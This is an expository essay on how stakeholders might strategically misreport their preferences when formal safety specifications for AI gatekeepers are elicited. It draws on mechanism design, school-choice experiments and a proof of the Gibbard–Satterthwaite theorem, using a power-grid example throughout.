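# Strategic misreporting and incentive compatibility in eliciting AI safety requirements

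## How stakeholders' reports become a safety specification

Strategic misreporting means misstating one's beliefs or wants to a decision procedure in order to change its result. For example, a voter might rank their favorite candidate's strongest rival last instead of second, or a department might pad its budget request because it expects a cut. Economists call a procedure incentive compatible if participants do best by answering truthfully. For more than half a century they have looked for such procedures, mostly in auctions, elections and public spending.

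In one family of AI safety proposals, designers want to specify mathematically which effects of an AI system are acceptable, and then prove that the system stays within those limits. Stakeholders such as a hospital, a power company and a consumer group will want different limits, so someone has to ask each of them what it requires and combine the answers into a single formal specification. A stakeholder that knows this may do better by asking for more than it wants.

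### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches and described its three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof, or at least a bound, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

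Formally, a policy π is a rule that maps everything the AI system has observed and done so far to its next action, or to a probability for each possible action. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because modellers often cannot justify any single probability, especially for human behaviour. A guarantee must then hold for every distribution in the set. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

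An example comes from Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme: an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. One can write it as

P(injured under π, and uninjured if the AI does nothing) ≤ p, for every distribution P that m allows,

and let ψ equal 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it fails.

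People choose p in this formula, and they decide what counts as an injury and whether "doing nothing" is the right comparison. They also build and audit the world model, which may rest on facts that only one of them knows, such as how long a hospital's backup generators last. Dalrymple and colleagues write that collective deliberation should ideally settle the choice of risk criteria. They add that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which allows a cap on a probability but rules out an open-ended instruction to produce ever more welfare.

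The resulting guarantee depends on several conditions, including an accurate world model, and the paper offers a simple adjustment for error in that model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per day, a proof covering a year supports about 69 per cent confidence. No comparable adjustment exists for a specification based on false answers. Designers who are unsure which specification is right may use a distribution over several, but a distribution estimated from slanted answers will be slanted too.

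One advantage that Dalrymple and colleagues list is that parties who distrust one another can all inspect the specification and check the certificate, much as states check one another's compliance with nuclear treaties. These checks can show whether the system conforms to the specification, but not whether the reports behind the specification were honest. A verifier will certify a cap that came from bluffing as rigorously as one that came from candid answers.

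### What ARIA asked for

Dalrymple's thesis launched a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research in the United Kingdom. The plan was to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check the behaviour of other AI systems against a world model and a specification. Dalrymple saw a danger that, if the programme succeeded, its methods could also make AI obey specifications that some of the affected people had no part in. The programme therefore included a strand on social questions, Technical Area 1.4 (TA1.4).

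ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals for that strand, offered £3.4 million to two to six teams for up to 18 months. Its open problems included finding tools and processes for collective deliberation about safety specifications and acceptable risk, and finding social choice mechanisms or "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances are irreconcilable. A bargaining solution is a formula that picks a single agreement based on what each party would get from every possible agreement and what each would get without one. The call also covered how to elicit societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. Regulators already use these curves for nuclear power and aviation.

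ARIA wanted usable outputs: mathematical theories, algorithms that the programme's software could run, and decision procedures that an organisation could write into its bylaws. None of the listed problems is about whether stakeholders will answer honestly. Yet a bargaining formula depends on how much each party values an agreement and how well it could do without one, which are the quantities a party can most easily hide.

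ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme funded "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach", a project led by Markus Brill, a social choice theorist now at Oxford. His team set out to elicit stakeholders' preferences about risk thresholds and safety conditions and combine them into specifications that a gatekeeper could use.

The project has published at least one paper on the subject, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026). The paper considers which options a society should consent to when its members disagree. One of its cases is autonomous energy grids, whose operators must decide which actions the system may take without human approval. Each voter reports a utility for every option and marks the acceptable ones. The output is a set of permitted options, of any size. The paper gives three grounds for excluding an option: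 too few people accept it, it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or a decisively better option exists. To balance the first two grounds, the team favours a rule called the approval-weighted veto core, which permits only options that at least half the voters accept. The rule also lets a group of s voters out of n block a share s/(n − s) of the options, so 20 voters in 100 can block a quarter of them.

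Dong and colleagues acknowledge that all of this depends on truthful reports, and they leave incentive compatibility to future work. Their experiments do not test it either, since the data are synthetic or come from surveys and annotation exercises, where respondents presumably had little to gain from a false answer.

A small example shows why the assumption of honest reporting matters. Under the paper's simpler rule for protecting minorities, the disapproval veto core, a group that makes up a share q of the voters can block an option if every member disapproves of it and they all strictly prefer more than a share 1 − q of the options to it. Suppose two voters face options a, b, c and d. The first ranks them a, b, c, d and approves only a. The second ranks them b, a, c, d and approves only b. If both are honest, together they block c and d, while a and b receive consent. Now suppose the first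 voter claims the ranking a, c, d, b. This puts three-quarters of the options above b, and one voter out of two needs only more than half, so the first voter can block b without the second. Together the voters still block c and d, so only a, the first voter's favourite, receives consent.

The wider programme has meanwhile dropped the strand meant to train specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general frontier models were acquiring the needed capabilities anyway. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, kept TA1.4 and listed "preference elicitation and aggregation" first among its concerns. It proposes building on several literatures, including mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with incentives to misreport. Ammann also observes that as AI takes over the search for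 proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. If so, the honesty of the inputs matters more as proofs become easier to produce.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme runs until the end of 2027. In early December 2026, its web page put cybersecurity at the centre, with £22 million for eight new projects on proofs for software and hardware. The page still lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration, but ARIA has cancelled the second funding round for physical applications like this. As a result, work on combining preferences has lost some of the settings in which stakeholders with real interests would have tested it.

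### A grid with three stakeholders

An electricity grid makes a convenient example, and the rest of the discussion will return to it. An AI controller runs the grid, deciding which power stations produce and, in a shortage, which districts lose supply. Let H be the number of hours in a year for which a customer is without power. The specification is a cap c on the expected value of H:

E[H] ≤ c, for every distribution that the world model allows,

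where c may be any number from 0 to 30. Three stakeholders have a say. A hospital trust, the body that runs the local hospitals, wants a cap of 1 hour. A households' association wants 4, because its members dislike power cuts but also pay for the reserve capacity that prevents them. The network operator wants 10, which would leave it more room to run the grid cheaply. Each has single-peaked preferences: it has one ideal cap, and caps get worse for it the further they lie from that ideal on either side.

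Suppose the three statements combine to give a cap of 5 hours, and the verifier proves an upper bound of 4.6 hours for the controller. The certificate is sound, and it would be equally sound if honest statements would have given a cap of 3 hours and one party had misreported to raise it to 5, even though the controller might not have met the lower cap. Whether any party should state a number other than its ideal depends on the rule that turns the three statements into the cap c.

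### Honesty as a property of the rule

A stakeholder's type, θᵢ for stakeholder i, is its private information, which includes its true preferences and whatever it alone knows. The hospital trust's type includes its ideal of 1 hour, how much worse 6 hours would be than 4, and the state of its generators. A report rᵢ is what the stakeholder submits to the procedure, which may be a ranking, a utility function, a threshold or a factual claim. It is a misreport if it differs from what the stakeholder believes or wants and is intended to change the outcome. A mechanism f is a rule that turns the reports into an outcome, sometimes with payments. In the grid example, f takes three reports and returns a cap.

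Write uᵢ(x, θᵢ) for the utility that stakeholder i with type θᵢ gets from outcome x, and r₋ᵢ for the reports of all the others. A mechanism is strategyproof if

uᵢ(f(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

for every stakeholder, every type, every alternative report rᵢ and every r₋ᵢ. In words, no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A stakeholder facing such a mechanism need not guess what the others will do.

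Bayesian incentive compatibility asks for less. Here honesty has to be best only on average, given the stakeholder's beliefs about the others' types and provided that they are honest:

E[uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(f(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)],

where the expectation runs over the others' types θ₋ᵢ as stakeholder i, knowing its own type, believes them to be distributed. Every strategyproof mechanism passes this test, but many mechanisms that pass it are not strategyproof. The weaker condition gives designers more room, and it is also more fragile. If the hospital trust learns what the operator is going to say, or suspects it of bluffing, a rule that rewarded the trust's honesty on average may stop doing so.

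Both definitions assume that stakeholders state their types directly, whereas real procedures have committees, offers, counter-offers and votes on amendments. The revelation principle shows that a plain questionnaire can achieve whatever these more elaborate procedures can. Suppose that in some procedure each stakeholder i has a plan of action sᵢ(θᵢ) that is best for it when its type is θᵢ, whatever the others do. Let g be the rule that determines the outcome from everyone's actions. Then some strategyproof mechanism that asks only for types yields the same outcome for every combination of types.

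The proof builds that mechanism directly. Define

f(θ₁, …, θₙ) = g(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ)).

In effect, the organiser gives each stakeholder a negotiator, who hears the client's true wishes and then bluffs in whatever way the original procedure rewards. Suppose stakeholder i could gain under f by reporting rᵢ instead of θᵢ. Then, for some actions open to the others, it could have gained in the original procedure by following the plan sᵢ(rᵢ) instead of sᵢ(θᵢ). This contradicts the assumption that sᵢ(θᵢ) was best whatever the others did. The proof of the Bayesian version is the same, except that "best whatever the others do" becomes "best on average, given that the others follow their own plans".

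By the revelation principle, a designer who wants to know what any procedure could achieve need only consider mechanisms that reward honest reports. If none of those produces a desired outcome, extra rounds of deliberation will not produce it through strategic play either, though they may change what people want. A mechanism that rewards honesty may still have other equilibria in which people lie. The principle also assumes that stakeholders can state their whole type, which is easy for a cap in hours and much harder for a societal risk curve. It can fail under partial verification, where an auditor can rule out or catch some false reports but not others. There may also be no satisfactory rule that rewards honesty. When there are three or more possible outcomes and preferences may take any form, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that every such rule gives the decision to one fixed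 participant.

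## What stakeholders can misstate, and how often people do

A stakeholder can misstate anything the organisers ask about. In the grid example, the organisers might ask the hospital trust, the households' association and the network operator to rank possible caps, score them, or say which ones they cannot accept. They might also ask what each party would do without an agreement, and what it knows about its own equipment. Each question allows a different kind of misreport.

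### Five kinds of misreport

Suppose three stakeholders rank caps of 1, 4 and 10 hours. A cap gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, and ties go to the stricter cap. If everyone is honest, the 4-hour cap wins with four points, against three for 1 hour and two for 10 hours. The trust's true order is 1, 4, 10. If it instead submits 1, 10, 4, falsely claiming to prefer a 10-hour cap to a 4-hour cap, every cap gets three points and the 1-hour cap, the trust's favourite, wins the tie-break.

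A stakeholder can also rank the options honestly but exaggerate how strongly it prefers one to another. Suppose the organisers ask for scores from 0 to 100 and choose the cap with the highest total. The association's honest scores are 100 for the 4-hour cap, 80 for the 1-hour cap and 40 for the 10-hour cap. With the other parties' scores added, the 1-hour cap beats the 4-hour cap by 200 to 190. If the association keeps the same order but cuts its 80 to 20 and its 40 to 0, the 4-hour cap wins by 190 to 140. People who rate AI outputs for training data can exaggerate in the same way.

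A stakeholder invents a red line when it claims that nothing could make an outcome acceptable, even though it could tolerate that outcome. The trust might say that it cannot accept more than 2 hours, when 6 would be difficult but tolerable. In a formal specification, a red line usually becomes a constraint, and then no benefit to the other parties can outweigh it.

A stakeholder can overstate its fallback, which is how well it would do without an agreement. The operator may say that if talks fail it will keep running the grid on its present software, while knowing that the supplier will stop supporting that software next year. A party that seems able to walk away can usually hold out for better terms.

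Finally, a stakeholder can make a false factual claim. The trust may say that its backup generators run for 2 hours when they ran for 8 in the last test. This claim goes into the world model, not the specification, so the verifier may end up with a proof that doesn't apply to the real hospitals. A lie about what the trust wants would distort the cap instead. An engineer can test the generators, but no instrument can measure how much the trust would mind a sixth hour without power. Claims about a fallback often mix facts, such as the supplier's plans, with preferences, such as the operator's willingness to put up with unsupported software.

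### Errors, changes of mind, advocacy and wider manipulation

If the trust's engineer misreads the test log and writes 2 hours instead of 8, the error harms the world model as much as a lie would. The trust has still not misreported, because it believed the figure. An auditor can show that the figure is false by testing the generators, but needs evidence of what the trust believed to show that it misreported.

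An honest change of mind can also look like misreporting. The households' association might ask for 4 hours in March, hear from dialysis patients in May, and ask for 3 hours in June. Both requests are honest, but someone who sees only the two numbers could think either one was a bluff. Open advocacy isn't misreporting either. If the operator publishes its real costs and buys advertisements arguing for a 10-hour cap, it is trying to change the outcome without hiding anything about itself.

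Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses "manipulation" broadly, for any action that alters society's aggregate values to suit the actor. Tactical voting is only one example. Baum sorts the others by three decisions that every procedure for combining values involves: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or gerrymander. Even after the system is designed, someone could change the society it measures. In one extreme example, an actor kills everyone who holds a rival ethical view, and an AI system built to follow the values of everyone alive then adopts the killer's view.

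In the grid example, the operator might exert a milder influence of this kind by persuading the organisers to leave out a tenants' union, to remind households of their bills before asking about power cuts, or to weight each answer by electricity sold. A strategyproof mechanism would not prevent this, because the definition of strategyproofness takes the participants, their preferences and the rule as fixed. Baum does not think all such influence is wrong, since teaching ethics also changes what people value. Designers have to decide which influences are legitimate, and they cannot do so by consulting society's aggregate values, because those values depend on which influences are allowed.

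### Is strategic reporting wrong?

The points system in the ranking example dates from 1770, when Jean-Charles de Borda proposed it to the French Academy of Sciences. When critics pointed out that voters could game it, he replied that he meant it only for honest men. Most theorists since then have treated manipulation as a defect, but *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) argues that democrats should not worry about it.

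Dowding and van Hees first argue that manipulation can be honest. In the 2000 American presidential election, some people who preferred Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because Nader could not win and they wanted to stop George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees consider these votes sincere. A shopper who buys beer because he cannot afford champagne has not lied about preferring champagne, and the Nader supporters likewise chose the best outcome within reach. On this account, manipulation is sincere when people move an option to the top of their ballots in order to get that option.

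Insincere manipulation, by contrast, means supporting one option to get another. For example, a committee of four might keep the status quo, x, unless some other option has more first places than any rival. One member puts x first, one puts y first, and two put z first, so z wins. The member who favours x likes z least, and so pretends to favour y. Now y and z tie with two first places each, and the committee keeps x. The trust's manipulation of the points system was also insincere, because it moved up the cap it liked least to win the one it already ranked first.

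Dowding and van Hees prove that a voting rule allows only sincere manipulation exactly when it meets a condition they call top-monotonicity. The condition requires that the current winner still win if every voter who changes their ballot ranks that winner first on the new one. Ordinary plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, meets this condition. So anyone who objects only to insincere manipulation can use plurality voting, whatever the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies about manipulation in general.

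Mark Satterthwaite, one of the two people that theorem is named after, listed several other objections in his doctoral thesis that have nothing to do with sincerity. The most serious is that manipulation gives an advantage to voters who understand the system. Dowding and van Hees accept that it does, but blame unequal information rather than manipulation itself. They add that voters who want to vote strategically have to learn how the rule works and what their fellow citizens want, and that this is good for democracy. Satterthwaite also thought the effort of finding out other people's preferences was wasteful. Dowding and van Hees answer that this is how people come to compromise and form coalitions.

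It is easier to accept this answer for a national electorate than for a consultation about a power grid.

 

Learning to misreport effectively costs money, and the operator models the grid every day while the households' association may have two members of staff. Even among ordinary voters in recent British elections, richer people voted more strategically than poorer people, and older people more than younger people. Unlike an election, a cap on power cuts is supposed to record what people need, and every later proof relies on it.

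The defence also covers only some of the five misreports. It applies to a party that gives up its favourite cap to back a feasible one, as the Nader supporter does, but not to a party that lies about its generators. Dowding and van Hees discuss outright deceit, such as Bush supporters posing as Gore supporters so that Nader's supporters would feel free to vote for Nader. They regard such deceit as a fact of social life that gives everyone else a reason to find out more, which is some help where the others have the means to do so.

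### When a false answer pays

Much of the best evidence on misreporting comes from school choice, where families rank schools and a rule assigns the places. Researchers can measure honesty in the laboratory because they set each participant's preferences, by paying a stated amount that depends on which school the participant is assigned.

Chen and Sönmez (2006, *School choice*) ran such an experiment with 432 participants at the University of Michigan. In each session, 36 people competed for 36 places at seven schools. Each participant saw only their own payoffs, had 15 minutes to decide, and played once. In one version, the payoffs ranged from $16 for the best school to $2 for the worst, and participants tended to want the same schools. In the other, the payoffs were random.

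The experiment compared three rules. Under the Boston mechanism, which several American cities then used, each school first fills its places from the students who ranked it first, and considers those who ranked it second only if places remain. A student rejected by a popular first choice may find that their second choice is full as well. Under the Gale–Shapley rule, also known as deferred acceptance, each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they can displace someone the school was holding. Because no acceptance is final until the end, a student loses nothing by first trying a school that is unlikely to admit them, so ranking schools honestly is optimal. This is also true under top trading cycles, which lets students swap places at schools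 where they have priority.

About 80 per cent of participants misreported their school preferences under the Boston mechanism, against 53 per cent under top trading cycles and 36 per cent under Gale–Shapley. Most of the false answers under Boston were sensible as strategy. When participants tended to want the same schools, about three-quarters moved up the school in their own district, where they had priority. The placement office in Minneapolis encouraged real parents to do likewise, advising them to make their second and third choices "realistic".

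The false lists also made the Boston mechanism look better than it was. About 71 per cent of participants got the school they had listed first, but only 28.5 per cent got the school they really liked best. Evaluations of real school systems had also relied on stated choices. Chen and Sönmez cite Cookson's report that 75 per cent of children entering the schools of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had got their first choice. The organisers of a safety consultation could make the same mistake if they reported how many of the stated requirements the final specification satisfied.

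### When honesty is the best policy

The 36 per cent rate of misreporting under Gale–Shapley is harder to explain, because those participants had nothing to gain by it. The unfamiliar task and the small sums might be the reason. Two later studies instead looked at people making decisions that would shape their careers.

New American doctors get their hospital training posts through a national match that uses a version of deferred acceptance. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, recruited 1,714 medical students from 25 schools shortly after the deadline for the real match. The students ranked five imaginary training programmes, each worth a gift card of between $7.50 and $50, and the researchers told them that the same algorithm would place them. They only had to list the programmes in order of value, but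 23.3 per cent did not. Most of these students changed the order, and fewer left programmes out.

Those students earned $18.20 on average, against $22.80 for the others. Misreporting does not account for the whole gap. The researchers had randomly given each student a test score that affected their chances, and students with low scores misreported more often. Advice from the match's official website seemed to help, as students who had taken it were about 10 percentage points more likely to answer honestly after the researchers controlled for other factors. Advice from fellow students made no clear difference. Mistrust of the organisers cannot explain much of the misreporting, since 97 per cent trusted them to run the algorithm honestly.

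*"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, examines real decisions in the match for graduate places in psychology in Israel. Two of the three had helped to design the match, and its organisers told applicants repeatedly that honesty was optimal. Some programmes offered the same place with or without funding, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. Funding carried prestige and no obligations, so hardly anyone could have preferred the unfunded version. Yet 137 of the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that could show such a preference (19.5 per cent) ranked the unfunded version above the funded one or left the funded one out. The true rate of misreporting was probably higher, because this method cannot detect an applicant who ranked a less preferred programme first.

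Not all of these people were trying to change the outcome. The studies count any gap between a person's list and their preferences, but a misreport in the strict sense requires that intention. Rees-Jones, in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, asked students at 23 medical schools about their real lists. About 17 per cent said that their list did not reflect their true preferences, but only 5 per cent gave strategic reasons. The rest of the 17 per cent may have made mistakes or thought about their families' wishes when they answered the question.

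Cleverer or better-informed people do not always misreport less under these rules. In *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?*, Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues (2017) reviewed evidence from several countries and found that misreporting was more common among people with lower cognitive ability and among those who expected stiff competition. The medical students fit that pattern. But in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found that participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less truthful. In their experiment, 324 parents and 216 students competed in groups of 18 for places worth up to £55. Only 26 per cent of parents and 22 per cent of students were truthful under deferred acceptance, although 88 per cent of all participants had passed a quiz on the rules.

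Freer and colleagues think the parents were deliberately applying rules of thumb that suit other situations. Parents rarely made the crudest error, ranking a favourite school below first place when they were certain to get in. Earlier experiments with deferred acceptance found that anywhere from 16 to over 90 per cent of participants answered truthfully, so the figure of 26 per cent reflects the experiment's design as much as the parents' behaviour. Under deferred acceptance, misreporting never helped, and it rarely changed anyone's school. Under the experiment's two manipulable rules, a false list was significantly more likely to change the outcome, often for the worse.

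### Making honesty obvious

If people misreport because they cannot see that honesty is optimal, a simpler procedure may help. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) defines "simpler" precisely. An honest strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where someone could first depart from it, the best result they could get by departing is no better than the worst result from staying honest. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if everyone has such a strategy.

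Two auctions show the difference. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the prize at $10 should bid $10. But a bid of $11 might win the prize for $3, and a bid of $10 might lose, so the best result of overbidding beats the worst result of honesty. To see that overbidding never helps, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. In an ascending auction, the price rises in public until only one bidder remains, and the bidder can see when to quit without thinking about rivals. Below $10, quitting brings nothing, and staying until $10 cannot bring a loss. Above $10, staying cannot bring a gain and may bring a loss.

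Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. In one task, each group shared out four cash prizes in order of priority. When participants submitted ranked lists in advance, 36 per cent of games ended differently from how they would have with honest lists. When participants took turns picking from the remaining prizes, the figure was 7 per cent. Li later ran a one-off version with 404 participants and prizes of up to $15, and the figures were 40 per cent and 8 per cent. Rising-price auctions also produced smaller errors than sealed-bid auctions.

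Experimenters in Berlin later repeated the auctions with some intermediate designs. About half of the improvement came from showing bidders a rising price after they had submitted sealed bids, which does not make honesty obvious in Li's sense. Almost 40 per cent came from letting bidders see how many rivals remained. Live bidding, which the theory requires, added only 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant, although it did help in the first few rounds. Good presentation and feedback may therefore produce much of the improvement expected from Li's condition.

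Obvious strategyproofness is also a demanding condition. Li proved that no obviously strategyproof procedure can carry out top trading cycles among three or more people, and none exists for the kind of stable matching used in the medical match. Li also showed that the obviously strategyproof rules are exactly those an organiser can run by making each participant only promises that the participant can check. This is an advantage when stakeholders distrust the organisers, because they don't have to trust them to handle other people's reports properly.

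Participants have had reason to doubt assurances that honest reporting is in their interest. Li (2024) recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* that the organisers of the American medical match once gave applicants this assurance while running a version of the algorithm that was not strategyproof for them. Google made a similar false claim about its advertising auctions. Li believes that both were genuine mistakes.

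### Surveys, compliance costs and AI rules

Eliciting risk tolerances from the public, as ARIA's call for proposals envisaged, is more like running a survey than a school match. Economists have long asked people what they would pay for public goods such as cleaner water, and argued about whether the answers mean anything. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, a commentary on their own 2007 paper, Carson and Groves start with whether respondents think the survey might affect a decision they care about. If respondents don't think so, any answer serves them equally well, and economic theory makes no prediction. If they do, their best answer depends on the form of the question.

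Under certain conditions, respondents have no reason to lie when asked a single yes-or-no question about a public project that everyone would have to pay for if it went ahead. They do have a reason to lie when asked about voluntary donations. Someone who wants the project gains by promising a generous donation, so that the fundraising begins, and then giving little and letting others pay. The survey then overstates what people are willing to pay, and the donations understate it.

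The theory that people answer strategically is clearer than the evidence for it. Researchers in Germany and Switzerland presented survey questions as referendums, which should have reduced strategic answers, but did not find the expected effect on what people said they would pay. People also tend to say they would pay more in surveys than they spend in real markets, but this may be because the money is hypothetical, so a high figure alone does not show that someone answered strategically.

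The same problem arises with regulated companies, which have a motive to exaggerate what a new rule will cost them. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 regulations. The forecasts of total cost were too high in 14 cases and too low in only 3. But for rules from the two main American agencies in the sample, forecasts of cost per unit, such as per tonne of pollution removed, were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were often lower than forecast because regulators had misjudged the starting point or because companies did not fully comply. Unexpected innovation also cut costs, especially under rules that used economic incentives. Companies may still have exaggerated, but forecasts can be too high without any dishonesty.

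AI companies have similar motives, and they lobby heavily. In July 2025, for example, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta made this objection openly, and its refusal to sign is some evidence that the objection was sincere. Spending on lobbying shows how much a company cares about a rule, but doesn't show that the company is misstating its views.

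Proving that a company misreported requires evidence that it told rule-makers something it did not believe. That evidence could be an internal forecast that contradicts the company's public one, or statements telling legislators that a rule would be ruinous and investors that it would be trivial. A company that threatened to leave a market and then stayed would raise suspicion, though it may have changed its mind. Such evidence seldom becomes public while a rule is being negotiated, so an absence of proven cases would not show that AI companies report honestly.

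### A few expert stakeholders

The hospital trust, the households' association and the network operator differ in many ways from students choosing imaginary schools, so none of the percentages above applies directly to them. Some of the differences make misreporting more likely. Chen and Sönmez's participants had 15 minutes for the task and about $15 at stake, and four-fifths of them still misreported when the rule rewarded it. An operator would have months and paid analysts to work out what to report, and a great deal of money at stake.

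The operator would also know more about the others. Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, found that people were much more likely to be truthful when they lacked information about the other participants. Dowding and van Hees argue that successfully manipulating an election requires knowing other voters' preferences, which is difficult in a large population. Three organisations that meet at every review of electricity prices know roughly what the others want. Each organisation's report will also often change the result, which a single vote among millions almost never does.

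Under a strategyproof rule, expertise should help because professional advisers can explain why honesty is optimal. Among the medical students, good advice was associated with more honest lists. But such explanations may not be enough, since the parents in Freer and colleagues' experiment passed the quiz and still misreported. People who negotiate for a living may also pad their figures out of habit.

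Stakeholders may also have good reasons to misreport if they expect to meet again. Li notes that repeating a game with a dominant strategy usually produces a game without one, so a rule that makes honesty optimal for one specification may not make it optimal for a series of them. If the trust admits this year that it could accept 4 hours, the operator will remember it next year.

Organisers will also find misreports harder to detect than the experimenters did, because nobody assigns the trust its preferences. They could borrow a method from the Israeli study and include a pair of options in which one is clearly better, such as the same cap with and without a free spare generator. A stakeholder that declined the generator would be either confused or answering strategically. A sensible answer would be little evidence of honesty, since an expert could easily spot the test.

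Some misreporting is likely under any rule, so designers need to know how far a stakeholder's mistaken report would move the cap, as well as whether a stakeholder could gain by misreporting on purpose. Under deferred acceptance, most false lists in the parents' experiment left the result unchanged. When a rule sets the cap from only three reports, a false report may be much more likely to change it.

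## Why no general rule rewards honesty: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

With only three stakeholders, one false ranking can decide the cap. The hospital trust's did so under Borda's points system, with ties going to the stricter cap. The table shows the points under the trust's true ranking (1, 4, 10 hours) and its false one (1, 10, 4). The households' association ranks the caps 4, 1, 10, and the network operator ranks them 10, 4, 1.

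| Cap | Association | Operator | Trust, honest | Total | Trust, misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 hours | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The organisers could instead break ties toward the laxer cap. The trust's lie would then produce a cap of 10 hours, the result it likes least. But the new tie-break would reward the operator for lying in other cases. If the association's order were 4, 10, 1, the 4-hour cap would again win an honest count, but the operator could force a three-way tie by submitting 10, 1, 4, and the 10-hour cap would win. Other scoring systems can also reward lying, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem explains why.

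### What the theorem states

In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote that a voting procedure in which strategic voting never benefits the voter seemed unlikely to exist. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite later independently proved them right.

Let f be a rule that takes one ranking of the options from each stakeholder and returns a single option. Suppose that

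- f accepts every combination of rankings without ties;
- at least three options can win, meaning that for each of them some combination of rankings makes f return it; and
- f is strategyproof, so that no stakeholder can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Then f is dictatorial, meaning that the same stakeholder's favourite among the options that can win is always the result. The converse also holds, because a dictator gains nothing by lying and nobody else's report affects the result.

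The second condition concerns the options that can win, which may be fewer than the options on the ballot. Weber's *Alternatives vs. Outcomes* showed that adding dummy options that never win does not escape the theorem, because a strategyproof rule has to ignore where people rank them. If moving a dummy in the trust's ranking changed the result from a to b, the trust would still rank a and b in the same order, so in one of the two cases it would gain by submitting the other ranking.

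Before the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Kenneth Arrow had proved an impossibility theorem about rules that combine individual rankings into a complete collective ranking. Demuynck (2026) points out in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* that a group usually needs only one choice. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that making only one choice is no easier for a group that wants honest reports.

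### A proof

*A new induction proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Bandhu and Kumar, 2025) gives an argument short enough to follow in full. It is easiest to start with two stakeholders, the trust and the operator, and leave out options that cannot win.

If some combination of rankings makes an option *a* win under a strategyproof rule, then *a* must also win whenever everyone ranks it first. We can start from that combination and replace the rankings one at a time with ones that put *a* first. If a replacement made *a* lose, a stakeholder whose true ranking was the new one could make *a* win by submitting the old one. No one can gain by lying under a strategyproof rule, so *a* still wins after every ranking has been replaced.

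Now suppose the trust ranks a first and b second, while the operator ranks b first and a second. Either a or b must win. If some third option c won, the trust could copy the operator's ranking, and b would win because both ballots put it first. The trust prefers b to c, so this lie would pay. Suppose that a wins. (If b wins instead, the rest of the proof works with the two stakeholders' roles reversed.)

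It follows that the trust gets a whenever it ranks a first:

1. Keep the trust's ranking and give the operator any other ranking with b first. The winner is still a or b, because otherwise the trust would copy the operator. It cannot be b, because then the operator, with its original ranking, would have gained by submitting this new one. So a wins.
2. Now give the trust any other ranking with a first. Again a wins, because otherwise the trust could return to its previous ranking and get its favourite.
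3. Finally, let the operator submit any ranking at all. Suppose one of these rankings made some option c win instead of a. Consider an operator that truly ranks b first and c second (or simply b first, if c is b). By step 2, a wins if this operator is honest, but it could get c by lying, and it prefers c to a. So no such ranking exists.

The trust's power extends to every other option. Take any option x other than a, and a third option y. Suppose the trust ranks x first and y second, and the operator ranks y first and x second. By the same reasoning, either the trust gets x whenever it ranks x first, or the operator gets y whenever it ranks y first. The operator cannot have that power over y, because if the trust ranked a first and the operator ranked y first, both options would have to win. So the trust always gets its favourite, which makes it a dictator. Only this step needs a third option.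 With two options the step fails, and a majority vote is strategyproof.

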